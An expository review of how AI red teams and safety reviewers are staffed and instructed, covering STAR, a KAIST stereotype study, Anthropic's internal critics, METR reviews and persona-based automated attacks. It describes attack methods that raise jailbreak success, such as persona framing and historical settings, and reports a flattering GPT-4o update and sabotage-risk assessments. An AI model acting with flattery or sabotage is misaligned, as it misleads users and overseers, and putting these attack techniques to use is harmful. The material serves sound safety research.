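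STAR's largest clusters concerned gender and race bias, racism and medical topics, as the researchers had intended. The researchers conclude that specific instructions give more control without bunching the attacks together. Their counts only partly support this, since the three largest clusters contain 56% of the STAR conversations, compared with 52% for Ganguli and colleagues and 43% for the DEF CON contest.

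These exercises tested different models, with different people, in different years and for different purposes, so comparing them cannot show what effect the instructions had. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on existing datasets instead of varying one feature at a time. A controlled test would randomly assign people from one pool to STAR's instructions or open-ended ones, with the same model and the same amount of time. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* examines how instructions can influence what testers find, whoever the testers are.

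The map also shows what people talked about, whether or not the model failed, so measuring coverage would require an independent list of failures. The flagged conversations, a partial substitute, suggest some gaps. One cluster, about image analysis and software, contains 426 flagged conversations and none from STAR, whose attackers could not upload files.

STAR's parameters were more convincingly useful within the study itself, where choosing the targets at random let the researchers compare how the model treated different groups. They found no significant difference by race or gender alone, but they did find one when they considered the two together. The model was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about some groups of non-White women, which separate averages for women and for each race could have hidden.

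### Large disagreements, small group differences

An organisation may gain little by choosing annotators by demography. Even with STAR's nine-point gap for hate speech, group membership would account for only about 0.8% of the variation in verdicts if half the ratings came from each group.

Later work on image generators found similarly small average differences. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people in equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each image received about 30 ratings. Women tended to see more personal harm than men. The probability that a woman's score was higher than a man's was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, at 0.57. The figure for the oldest and youngest raters was 0.503.

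If the scores followed a bell curve, a probability of 0.57 would correspond to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gaps narrowed when people judged how harmful others would find the image, with probabilities of 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters. Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, partly because the researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed.

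Small average differences can still change whether a particular image is flagged. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images involving bias, Black, Latino and South Asian raters would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other raters would have passed. The share would probably be lower in a sample not chosen for disagreement. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also reports higher harm scores from women and non-White annotators, but it analyses the same collection of ratings, so it is not independent confirmation.

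Where raters come from can help predict their safety ratings, beyond what the usual demographic traits predict. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where they came from. Age, gender and ethnicity explained an average of 5.25% of the variation in raters' overall strictness, and cultural zone, such as Latin America, explained 5.08%. In six of the eight datasets, cultural zone improved predictions even after accounting for demographics.

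These percentages measure whether a group is stricter in general, so they probably understate the value of matching, which depends on how people judge content about their own group.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated that about 10% of items would seem unsafe to people from only one of four broad groups of countries, defined by cultural values. Some of these items may reflect chance, because the method allows groups with as few as three raters. Suppose every rater in two groups of three is equally likely to call an item safe or unsafe, so the groups' views don't differ. By the researchers' definition, 14 of the 64 possible sets of ratings, or 22%, would still make the item culturally sensitive. Most of the datasets had many more raters per item, which reduces this problem, but the estimate still fell from 10% to about 3% when the researchers used a stricter threshold.

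Choosing people by expertise does not remove individual differences either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI responses to mental health conversations. When rating how well the AI maintained boundaries, one expert gave 92% of the responses the same low score, while another's scores ranged from middling to high. An average of the three would match no expert's view, which is a reason to keep individual ratings and explanations, as STAR did.

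### Is a more sensitive annotator more accurate?

Weidinger and colleagues describe the in-group annotations as more sensitive, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. The extra conversations that members marked could be real violations that outsiders missed, false alarms, or a mixture. If 40 of every 100 conversations contain hate speech, both explanations in the table fit STAR's figures exactly.

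| | Real violations marked (of 40) | False alarms (of 60) | Total marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-group annotators | 26 | 15 | 41 |
| In-group annotators, if better at recognising violations | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| In-group annotators, if only stricter | 26 | 24 | 50 |

If members are better at recognising violations, matching reveals six more and adds three false alarms. If they are only stricter, it reveals no more and adds nine false alarms. Software researchers could tell these cases apart because they had planted the defects, but STAR had no independent record of which conversations were hateful.

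The same difficulty affects Rastogi and colleagues' finding that professional raters, trained in safety policy, often passed biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful. The paper calls these cases false negatives, which assumes the diverse raters were right. Rastogi and colleagues also had no demographic information about the professionals, so they could not tell whether the difference came from the professionals' backgrounds or their training.

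Whether an independent record is possible depends on what hate speech is. *Subjective Isms?* (2024) argues that researchers confuse hate with offence. Offence is a personal experience, but a sexist statement contains a stereotype about women whether or not a woman minds it. On this view, an annotator can be wrong about hate speech, and researchers could check annotations against a written definition. Members of the targeted group would still have an advantage if they recognised more stereotypes and coded phrases. They might also raise fewer false alarms, for example by recognising when people in their community use a slur affectionately with each other.

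Alternatively, an organisation could define a harmful answer as one that most members of the targeted group would find hateful. In-group annotators then have an obvious advantage, but two or three of them are a very small sample. If 60% of a group would find an answer hateful, the majority of three randomly chosen members would say so with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65

so the panel would misreport the group's view about a third of the time. With 15 members, the error rate would still be about 21%.

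Legitimacy is another argument for matching, and it does not depend on accuracy. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) asks who gets to define problematic model behaviour, and Weidinger and colleagues think the people affected arguably have the more legitimate claim to judge offence against their own group. This is a reason to give their judgement extra weight, but not a basis for predicting how many failures they will find.

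How much accuracy matters also depends on how people use the annotations. If a red team passes on a false alarm, somebody only has to read one more conversation. If a developer trains a model on many false alarms, the model may learn to avoid ordinary questions about the groups that the annotators wanted to protect.

### When people attack stereotypes about themselves

Red teamers who test an AI model for stereotypes about their own group have to produce insults aimed at people like themselves. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, studied this in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 people from universities outside the Seoul area, which many South Koreans look down on. The researchers describe the participants as graduates, but at least nine were still undergraduates.

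For 45 minutes, the participants tried to make commercial chatbots produce prejudiced statements about such universities. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Most struggled at first but improved quickly after their first success. They turned incidents they had lived through or heard about into realistic situations for the chatbot, such as job interviews and family conversations. When an answer gave them the uneasy feeling they remembered from real discrimination, some participants asked further questions about it.

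Participants' experience also affected what they considered harmful. They objected to answers that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it by their own efforts. An outsider might find such advice encouraging, just as an engineer might approve of Tessa's diet tips.

The participants completed psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The effect sizes in the table are in standard deviations of the change.

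| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | | 0.24 |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | | 0.71 |

The fall in esteem for the group is the least certain of these changes, because the researchers tested about ten scales and subscales, and a p-value of 0.049 could easily arise by chance among so many. But the interviews support it. One participant said of the chatbot's answers that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from so many people's writing. Five of the 20 participants had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

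Most participants nevertheless valued the experience and were willing to do it again. Fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short. Many were proud of exposing the problem and hoped their work would protect others, although people may emphasise such benefits when talking to the researchers who ran the session.

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not test participants' belief that outsiders could not have asked such probing questions. Participants had also received a set of attack templates, which might have helped anyone. STAR's results give some reason to doubt that outsiders would have succeeded less often, though they might have found different failures. Without a comparison group, the study also cannot show how much of the distress came from seeing prejudice against one's own group, since eliciting cruel remarks about anybody for 45 minutes might be upsetting.

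An experiment with four groups could answer both questions. Students from regional universities and students from prestigious ones in Seoul would each red-team a model for either the stereotype about regional universities or an unrelated one. If the personal connection causes the distress, the regional students should be more upset by the stereotype about themselves than by the other one, and the Seoul students should show a smaller difference. Independent annotators could compare the failures that each group found. A follow-up weeks later would show whether the effects last, which Kim and colleagues did not measure.

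To protect participants, the KAIST researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, paid people in full even if they stopped early, and monitored them for distress. They think red teams should also count a good answer from the model as a success, so that participants do not succeed only when they receive a hurtful one. Longer projects may need more support. Rastogi and colleagues provided a counsellor for a 12-week exercise in Punjab, and about 39% of the students used the service. Colleagues can also add to the discomfort. A participant in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practices, described feeling slightly uncomfortable when male colleagues presented work on detecting pornography.

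STAR's separate results for attacking and annotating suggest a way to reduce the burden on members of the affected group. They could first describe the harms that outsiders would not think of, as the students in Nigeria did. Outsiders could then carry out most of the attacks, and members could judge the answers. Members would still read hateful material, but they would spend less time trying to produce it. One KAIST participant, whose attacks all failed, felt ashamed of having kept trying to make a chatbot agree that people from regional universities are inferior.

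## How AI companies staff red teams and internal critics

AI companies use crowdworkers, in-house specialists, outside organisations and the general public to look for failures. Anthropic also has a permanent internal team that criticises its safety work. The companies publish accounts of what these people did, but they seldom give two kinds of reviewer the same task, so readers cannot tell from the accounts which kind finds more. Practitioners have also said in interviews that managers sometimes limit what testers may look for, or ignore what they find.

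### Who tested the models

Anthropic published a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The card puts hacking tests by the company's Frontier Red Team under one heading and external testing under another, so readers can see who was responsible for which results. Readers could compare the two teams only if both attempted the same tests.

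The company also didn't let staff use the model in agentic tools, which let a model carry out tasks by itself, until it went through a 24-hour testing window. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card, specialists in alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), interpretability (how it works internally) and security ran about 12 assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring.

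This does not prove that ordinary users are better reviewers than specialists, since the staff had more time and probably gave the model many more tasks. Suppose a bad behaviour appears once in 10,000 tasks. Specialists who run 2,000 tasks in a day have a chance of seeing it of

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

while staff who run 50,000 tasks over several weeks have a chance of more than 0.99, even if they are no more observant. These numbers are invented, but a short review by experts will usually miss rare failures for this reason alone.

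The table sets this exercise beside three older ones.

| Exercise | Who took part | Their task | What the account credits to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 American crowdworkers, 115 of whom completed a demographic survey | Provoke harmful answers on topics they chose | Successful attacks, which the anonymous survey could not link to workers' backgrounds |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 (STAR) | 313 people in the United States, some of them matched to the groups at risk by race and gender | Attack the model under set rules, or judge its answers | More findings of hate speech by members of the targeted group |
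| OpenAI, 2025 (GPT-4o update) | In-house experts and a small number of trial users | Talk to the model at length, or use it normally | Experts' unease about the model's behaviour, and users' approval of it |
| Anthropic, 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security | About 12 assessments in a 24-hour window | No evidence of coherent misaligned goals |

Only STAR compared two kinds of recruit on the same task. The other rows differ in the model, the year and the kind of failure people were looking for, so they can't be ranked. Companies may also publish elsewhere what these accounts leave out. Microsoft also red-teams its models, and its absence from the table doesn't indicate how much it discloses.

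### The public as testers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets a goal for its internal red team. By the time Anthropic's models can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, the team should be better at finding ways around the safeguards than all the participants in the company's established bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay members of the public who report flaws.

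That standard is demanding because a crowd can achieve high coverage even if each member is weak. If ten experts search independently and each has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For two hundred members of the public, also searching independently with a 2% chance each, it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%.

Some red teaming also takes place at public events. At the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,000 people tested chatbots from several companies. Singapore later ran a challenge in which participants from nine Asian countries tested models for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages.

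Assigning someone a role is a poor substitute for recruiting testers who speak the relevant language. A tester who speaks only English will almost certainly miss an insult that the model produces in Thai, and a hundred such testers would do little better. Local knowledge can also matter when everyone uses English, as with the Nigerian participants who objected to a picture of a cat's eye. But an event that attracts thousands of volunteers differs from a company's own tests in many other ways, so it is not possible to tell from the number of failures found there how much the participants' backgrounds contributed.

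### Anthropic's internal critics

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which started in 2024, is assigned the role of opponent, though it may agree with the work it reviews. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, its leader, Hubinger (2024), calls it a "second line of defense" behind the staff who test the models and build the safeguards. The team checks their reports for flaws. Posting on the forum LessWrong as evhub, Hubinger wrote that one of the team's core responsibilities was to identify the company's possible safety mistakes, and invited readers to suggest some.

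At the time of Hubinger's talk, the company's policy called for internal feedback on each report about a model's capabilities and safeguards. This feedback informed decisions by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Under the July 2026 version, the two receive internal feedback with each risk report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They must then share the report and the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

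Critics whose objections the chief executive rejects can therefore reach the people who supervise the chief executive. The policy states that the company may use the feedback to improve a report, but its procedure for approving reports does not require the authors to reply to each objection. In contrast, the lawyer for a candidate for sainthood once had to reply to the Promoter of the Faith's objections.

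Anthropic published one of the team's reviews in October 2025. It covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means actions that a model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report described the risk as very low but not completely negligible.

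According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the Stress-Testing team had the same information as the report's authors. It checked the facts, analysed many of the results independently and wrote a critique. The team accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but disagreed with some of the framing, doubted parts of the argument and evidence, and suggested improvements for future reports. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the criticism and thought that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the remaining disagreements.

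The exercise led the authors to substantially revise their list of ways sabotage might happen, and the company changed its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Bowman also mentions a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe the report examined. The authors attribute what they learned to both the drafting and the internal and external reviews, so it is unclear how much the internal critics contributed.

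The review came too late to affect the launch of Claude Opus 4, which had been available since May. It was a trial run of a process that the company expected to need for more capable models, and the report had taken about six months. A critic who starts after the launch can still improve the safeguards but cannot delay the release, as an opponent with that power might have done with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

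Because the team is free to agree, its objections are more informative than those of a critic who always objects. Its agreement is harder to interpret, because the report may have been right, or colleagues who share an employer and a way of thinking may have missed the same weaknesses. An outside reviewer with access to the same evidence can help determine which happened.

### Outside reviewers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had no financial relationship with Anthropic, reviewed the same report. It saw an unredacted version and could request information from many parts of the company. Like the internal team, it accepted the conclusion but disagreed on some details. Its questions also exposed a misunderstanding within Anthropic that insiders with full access had missed. The misunderstanding concerned whether training could have made the model's written reasoning a less reliable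 guide to harmful intentions.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and shared five passages that it withheld from the public, along with a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review.

METR came closer to rejecting a conclusion in another case, a February 2026 risk report that considered whether AI could automate AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR indicated that it would probably have disagreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions if it had seen only the original evidence. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see which objections the changes would address.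 METR also recommended that surveys of how staff use the models have larger samples and more precise answer options.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a risk report covers a model that passes the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they must publish their findings. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

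Anthropic describes external review as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. The company may divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. For now, the board and the trust may have to judge a report without the outside criticism, but Anthropic hopes eventually to have the full review finished first.

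### How organisations avoid or delay findings

Hiring critics helps only if managers let them look for serious problems and then act on what they find. *Organization Matters* reports interviews with 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or do related work. Eleven described testing that began after developers had finished the software, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding that late can mean expensive changes and a missed launch date, so managers have a strong reason not to want one.

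One interviewee's team found that it could interrupt core functions of a weather prediction system, and the defenders had no way to fix the weakness. Managers had at first considered using some of the team's fabricated weather stories to promote the product on social media, but they later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Both teams had members who were able and willing to find failures, so recruiting different people would not have solved the problem.

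Managers can also prevent unwelcome findings by narrowing the task. One outside expert, testing a chatbot for a government project, received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and had to check whether the chatbot would repeat them. A tester at a social media company worked from a similar list, and the team's discussions did not go beyond it. Such a test can show that a model avoids the listed words, but it would miss a harmful answer made up of ordinary words, such as Tessa's diet advice. An engineer at an online retailer described an attitude that can lead to minimal testing, in which the company was content to be the second least compliant in its industry as long as it was not the least.

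The people who do the testing often have little authority. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Young testers may notice things that senior engineers miss, but they are poorly placed to insist on delaying a launch. The Israeli sergeant whose warnings a lieutenant colonel dismissed was in a similar position.

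In at least one company, managers assigned the checking of AI-generated pornography to women because they saw women as more stable and less likely to quit, not because of what women might notice. A female tester said that men had originally done most of this work, but some complained about its effects or left, and managers gradually gave all of it to women. Only two of the 17 interviewees were women, and most of this account comes from one of them, so it does not show how common the practice is.

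The interviews also illustrate how little guidance an instruction to think like the user gives if nobody has decided who the user is. One tester tried to "take the user's perspective", but when the researchers asked whom red teaming was meant to protect, interviewees named groups as different as teenagers, shoppers and people who are easily misled.

Specialists do not always anticipate how users will experience a product. Psychologists helped one company with a therapy chatbot, and their standard questionnaires were sound, but users often became confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot asked the questions. Users were also too impatient for the full versions, so the company shortened them. The company needed the users' experience of talking to the chatbot as well as the psychologists' knowledge of mental health.

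One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs where the training suggests, and become less creative. This is a reason to use outside reviewers even when internal ones are free to criticise.

These are the testers' accounts, and their managers might describe the events differently. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers also looked for problems within organisations and did not measure how often companies fix what testers report. Still, the GPT-4o update shows that a large American company can also go ahead with a launch despite experienced testers' unease.

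A second interview study suggests that some failures go unnoticed because of how researchers design the tests. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts for language models. All had computer science backgrounds, and 15 were doctoral students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part, so the study is better evidence about academic practice than about companies.

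Twenty of the 22 practitioners treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. Several wanted good coverage, by which they meant covering the possible prompts rather than finding a large share of the existing failure modes. Nineteen tested the model's response to single messages instead of longer conversations. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook context and the particular user. Tessa gave Sharon Maxwell a calorie limit only after several questions, and the advice was dangerous because of who might receive it. A test that sends one message without specifying a user could easily miss both the advice and its danger.

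### How instructions change the results

Even two well-run red teams that look for the same harm in the same model may be hard to compare, because their instructions to testers may be very different. Michael Feffer and colleagues, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions. They ranged in length from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined each kind of harm in detail, while others let testers decide what counted as harm. Time limits ranged from half an hour to two weeks.

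Feffer and colleagues then measured how much the instructions matter, using an AI model as the attacker. They took instructions from five real exercises, including those run by Anthropic and by the KAIST researchers who studied stereotypes about regional universities. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) and at three levels of detail, which gave

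5 × 3 × 3 = 45

versions. With 100 attacks for each version on each of five target models, the total was 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The attacking model and the search procedure stayed the same throughout.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Names a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower category | 16.1% |
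| Names a specific harm within the category | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines the harm | 15.1% |
| No definition | 18.7% |

Instructions that named a specific harm instead of a broad one lowered the attack success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, but raised it for psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7%. The researchers suggest that a narrow instruction can direct the attacker to the best-defended part of a model. Against the largest target model, narrower instructions reduced the success rate for physical harm from 13.9% to 5.1%.

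A drop of that size could change a red team's report. A team that makes 20 independent attempts has about a 5% chance (0.861²⁰) of finding no physical harms with the broad wording and about a 35% chance (0.949²⁰) with the narrower one, even though the model is the same.

The evidence is stronger for the kind of harm and the level of detail, which Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied, than for length, examples or definitions, which they did not vary separately. Whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five original exercises they came from, so another feature of those exercises might explain the differences. The results were similar when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker or the target, but no people took part as attackers. People might depend less on the wording of the instructions, since they can ask the organisers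 to clarify it.

If people respond in a similar way, differences in instructions could easily hide the effect of who is on a team. Suppose two companies have equally safe models. One recruits only engineers and gives them examples, and they succeed in 21.7% of attempts. The other recruits a more varied team, which is truly better by four percentage points, but gives it no examples. That team succeeds in

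14.4 + 4 = 18.4%

of attempts. A reader of the two reports would conclude that the engineers were better attackers, when the varied team would have won under equal conditions. The gap of 7.3 points between instructions with and without examples is also more than twice the three-point difference between STAR's in-group and out-group attackers. STAR avoided this problem by giving both groups the same kind of instructions, but anyone who compares its success rates with those of another company's exercise will run into it.

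Examples may also raise the success rate without improving coverage, because they give the attacker a pattern to copy. To learn whether its instructions or recruits improve coverage, an organisation has to count the distinct failures that attackers find, as the software researchers did with planted defects.

Feffer and colleagues recommend that red teams publish their instructions along with their results. Some developers withhold the exact wording because it could help people misuse a model. Those developers could still state how long the instructions were, which harms they listed, whether they included examples or definitions, and how much time the testers had.

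## AI models assigned personas and roles

Developers can tell an AI model what to look for and whom to act as. A persona is a written description of a person that the model receives along with its task. For example, a persona might describe a political strategist who wants to win an election or a retired nurse who finds computers confusing.

By assigning personas to an AI model, researchers can test the effect of a role separately from the effect of the person who fills it. When a software inspector reads a document as a user would, the inspector's own experience also affects the findings. A model has the same training under every persona, so apart from chance, any difference in its results comes from the instruction. Researchers can also repeat the test thousands of times at little cost.

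Telling a model to adopt a persona cannot give it new knowledge, but it may lead the model to use knowledge it otherwise would not. If told to act as someone with an eating disorder, a model trained on the writing of many such people might ask the chatbot Tessa much the same questions as Sharon Maxwell did. Someone would still have to recognise that the answers were harmful. In automated red teaming, another model often judges the answers, and it may not flag a calorie limit as harmful.

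### Personas for attackers

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added personas to RainbowPlus, an existing method of automated red teaming. RainbowPlus starts with requests that a safe model should refuse. A language model then rewrites each request to fit a category of harm and a style of attack. In PersonaTeaming, the model is also given a persona for the rewriting. Personas of experts include a profession, relevant skills and a motive, while personas of ordinary users include details such as age, ethnicity, religion and wealth.

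The researchers wrote two personas of each kind by hand. They also built a system that generates new personas during the run, scores how well each new persona and the current one suit the request, and keeps whichever scores higher. GPT-4o wrote the attacks and judged whether they succeeded. The six target models came from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families.

The table gives averages across the six targets. The success rate is the share of attacks that produced an unsafe answer, and prompt diversity is higher when the attacks have fewer words in common.

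| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Attack success rate | Prompt diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 0.21 | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

Generated experts succeeded 46% more often than the baseline and produced more varied prompts. Generated users produced the most varied prompts, but their success rate was less than one percentage point above the baseline. The mother and yoga instructor personas did worse than no persona. Both had beaten the baseline in an earlier version of the work, *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested only GPT-4o. Each succeeded in 13% of attacks in that version, compared with 11% for the baseline. A persona's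 success against one model is therefore a poor guide to its success against others.

Deng, Jha and colleagues conclude that motives and goals seem to raise the success rate, while demographic and everyday details mainly raise variety. The results partly fit this conclusion, but the expert personas differed from the users in skills as well as motives, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The mother's prompts were also less varied than the baseline's, despite her demographic details. Among both experts and users, generated personas gave more varied prompts than handwritten ones, so some of the variety probably came from using many personas instead of one.

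The historical revisionist persona may have succeeded more because of its technique than its viewpoint. It set requests in earlier periods of history, and historical words were already typical of the baseline's successful attacks. A better test would give the attacker the same persona with and without a motive, and with and without demographic details.

Neither measure counts distinct failures, and even two attacks with no words in common can expose the same weakness.

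### The risk of caricature

Deng and colleagues warn that a persona built from traits such as race, religion and wealth can become a caricature, and they describe some of their own generated personas as fairly stereotypical. They also worry that red teams will treat marginalised identities as convenient tools for attack and forget that the tests should protect the people who have those identities.

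They suggest using such personas to check whether a model is equally safe for everyone. If a model refuses a dangerous request from most users but grants it when the user seems to be a rural retiree, the fault is in the model. To make this clear, they recommend that red teams report the personas that failed to produce harm as well as those that succeeded. They also advise describing a persona's circumstances, such as working night shifts or caring for a parent, instead of what members of a group are supposedly like. When the stakes are high, someone from the community should review the persona or help write it.

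The researchers also asked 11 people who test AI systems professionally to write personas and work with the resulting attacks. All but one wrote about themselves at least once, and they were more reluctant to push towards harmful content in the first person than with an invented character. One said writing "I" felt too close. An invented character might therefore reduce the distress that the KAIST participants felt when they attacked stereotypes about themselves, but the attacks might then draw less on the tester's own life.

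Participants who made more edits to the model's attacks had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The participant who wrote the most personas made only three edits and had no successes. Each edit gave the participant another attempt, which may explain part of the first correlation. With only 11 participants, the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

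### A council of five personas

Personas can also serve on a review panel. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested this on six real applications to a British research council. They planted 42 kinds of flaw, such as an inflated budget, an impossible timetable or a missing expert, in copies of the documents. This let them measure coverage, as in the experiments on software inspection.

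They compared three ways of using the same model, GPT-OSS-20B:

- **One reviewer** read the whole application at once.
- **A council** of five personas reviewed it independently. The five were a cost analyst, an ethics assessor, a technology enthusiast, a sceptic about methods and a champion of practical impact. They then ranked one another's reviews without knowing who had written them, and a chair combined the reviews, giving less weight to unusual comments.
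- **Review by section** divided the application into four parts, such as the team or the budget, and reviewed each with the summary or references it needed.

Three other models judged whether each review criticised the planted flaw. On a scale from 0 (no flaws found) to 1 (all found), the single reviewer and the council both scored 0.17, while review by section scored 0.29. The following percentages come from the published counts, with half credit for a partial answer.

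| Kind of flaw | One reviewer | Five-persona council | Review by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 27% | 31% | 39% |
| Timetable | 21% | 14% | 27% |
| Team's competence | 9% | 9% | 13% |
| Fit with the funding call | 36% | 32% | 53% |
| Clarity | 1% | 3% | 15% |
| Impact | 5% | 4% | 32% |

Including a persona for a subject did little to help the council find flaws in that subject. The council found 4% of the impact flaws with a champion of impact, slightly fewer than the single reviewer. It found slightly more of the funding flaws with a cost analyst.

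If five reviewers each had a 17% chance of finding a flaw and searched independently, the chance that at least one of them found it would be

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61

The council's actual score was far lower. Perhaps the personas mostly missed the same flaws because they were all the same model. The chair may also have discarded flaws that only one persona noticed, because a lone objection is unusual. Favouring agreement can make a verdict more balanced, but it is a bad way to collect failures. The scores for the combined reviews cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the study is better evidence against this kind of council than against personas in general.

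Review by section assigned no viewpoints. Its advantage probably came from giving the model less to read at a time. The single reviewer received the guidelines, the funding call and the whole application together, often more than 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in total. Like the research on perspective-based reading, this result suggests that a good procedure can matter more than a viewpoint.

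Its reviews were also harsher. In the applications where the researchers compared individual comments, 48% of its comments were negative, compared with 22% of the council's, and it gave lower marks. A harsher reviewer will flag more planted flaws but may also raise more false alarms, which the detection score doesn't count. Its marks were more consistent, though. About half of the variation in them reflected real differences between versions of the applications, compared with 14% for the single reviewer and 11% for the council. All six applications came from one university, so the results may differ for other fields and models.

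### How many personas are enough?

A larger panel may still find more if nobody filters its findings. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) built 32 persona judges that varied in age, region, expertise and personality. Each judge talked with a chatbot on 15 tasks, such as solving a technical problem or making a health decision, and kept a private diary of the chatbot's faults and strengths. Software then merged notes that seemed to describe the same thing.

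The number of distinct issues grew with the number of judges, *N*, roughly as

issues = 7.8 × N^0.69

This gives about 8 issues for one judge, 33 for eight judges and 85 for 32 judges. Doubling the panel multiplies the number of issues by 2^0.69, or about 1.6. The first eight judges contribute about four issues each on average, and the next 24 about two each.

The panel's average score for the chatbot stabilised sooner. The score's reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.29 with one judge, 0.77 with eight and 0.93 with 32. An organisation that stops adding judges once the average score is stable will therefore miss many issues.

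This pattern can arise without varied personas, because any repeated search will find common issues first and then slowly add rare ones. If each judge has a 50% chance of noticing a common issue, eight judges will almost certainly find it. If each has a 2% chance of noticing a rare one, eight judges will find it 15% of the time and 32 judges 48% of the time.

Jung and Na confirmed this by running 32 identical judges without personas on all 15 tasks. The number of issues found grew with an exponent of 0.67, almost the same as with personas, and the average score became reliable at nearly the same rate. When a chatbot and a judge both vary their words at random, each conversation is different, which is enough to keep turning up new issues. Two panels with the same exponent can still find different numbers of issues, because the exponent only measures how quickly the count grows.

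A smaller experiment, with three tasks and eight judges in each condition, compared the number of notes directly.

| Judges | Notes per conversation |
|---|---|
| Eight detailed personas | 13.2 |
| The same agent, repeated eight times | 12.8 |
| Eight simple personas | 9.0 |
| No persona | 8.6 |

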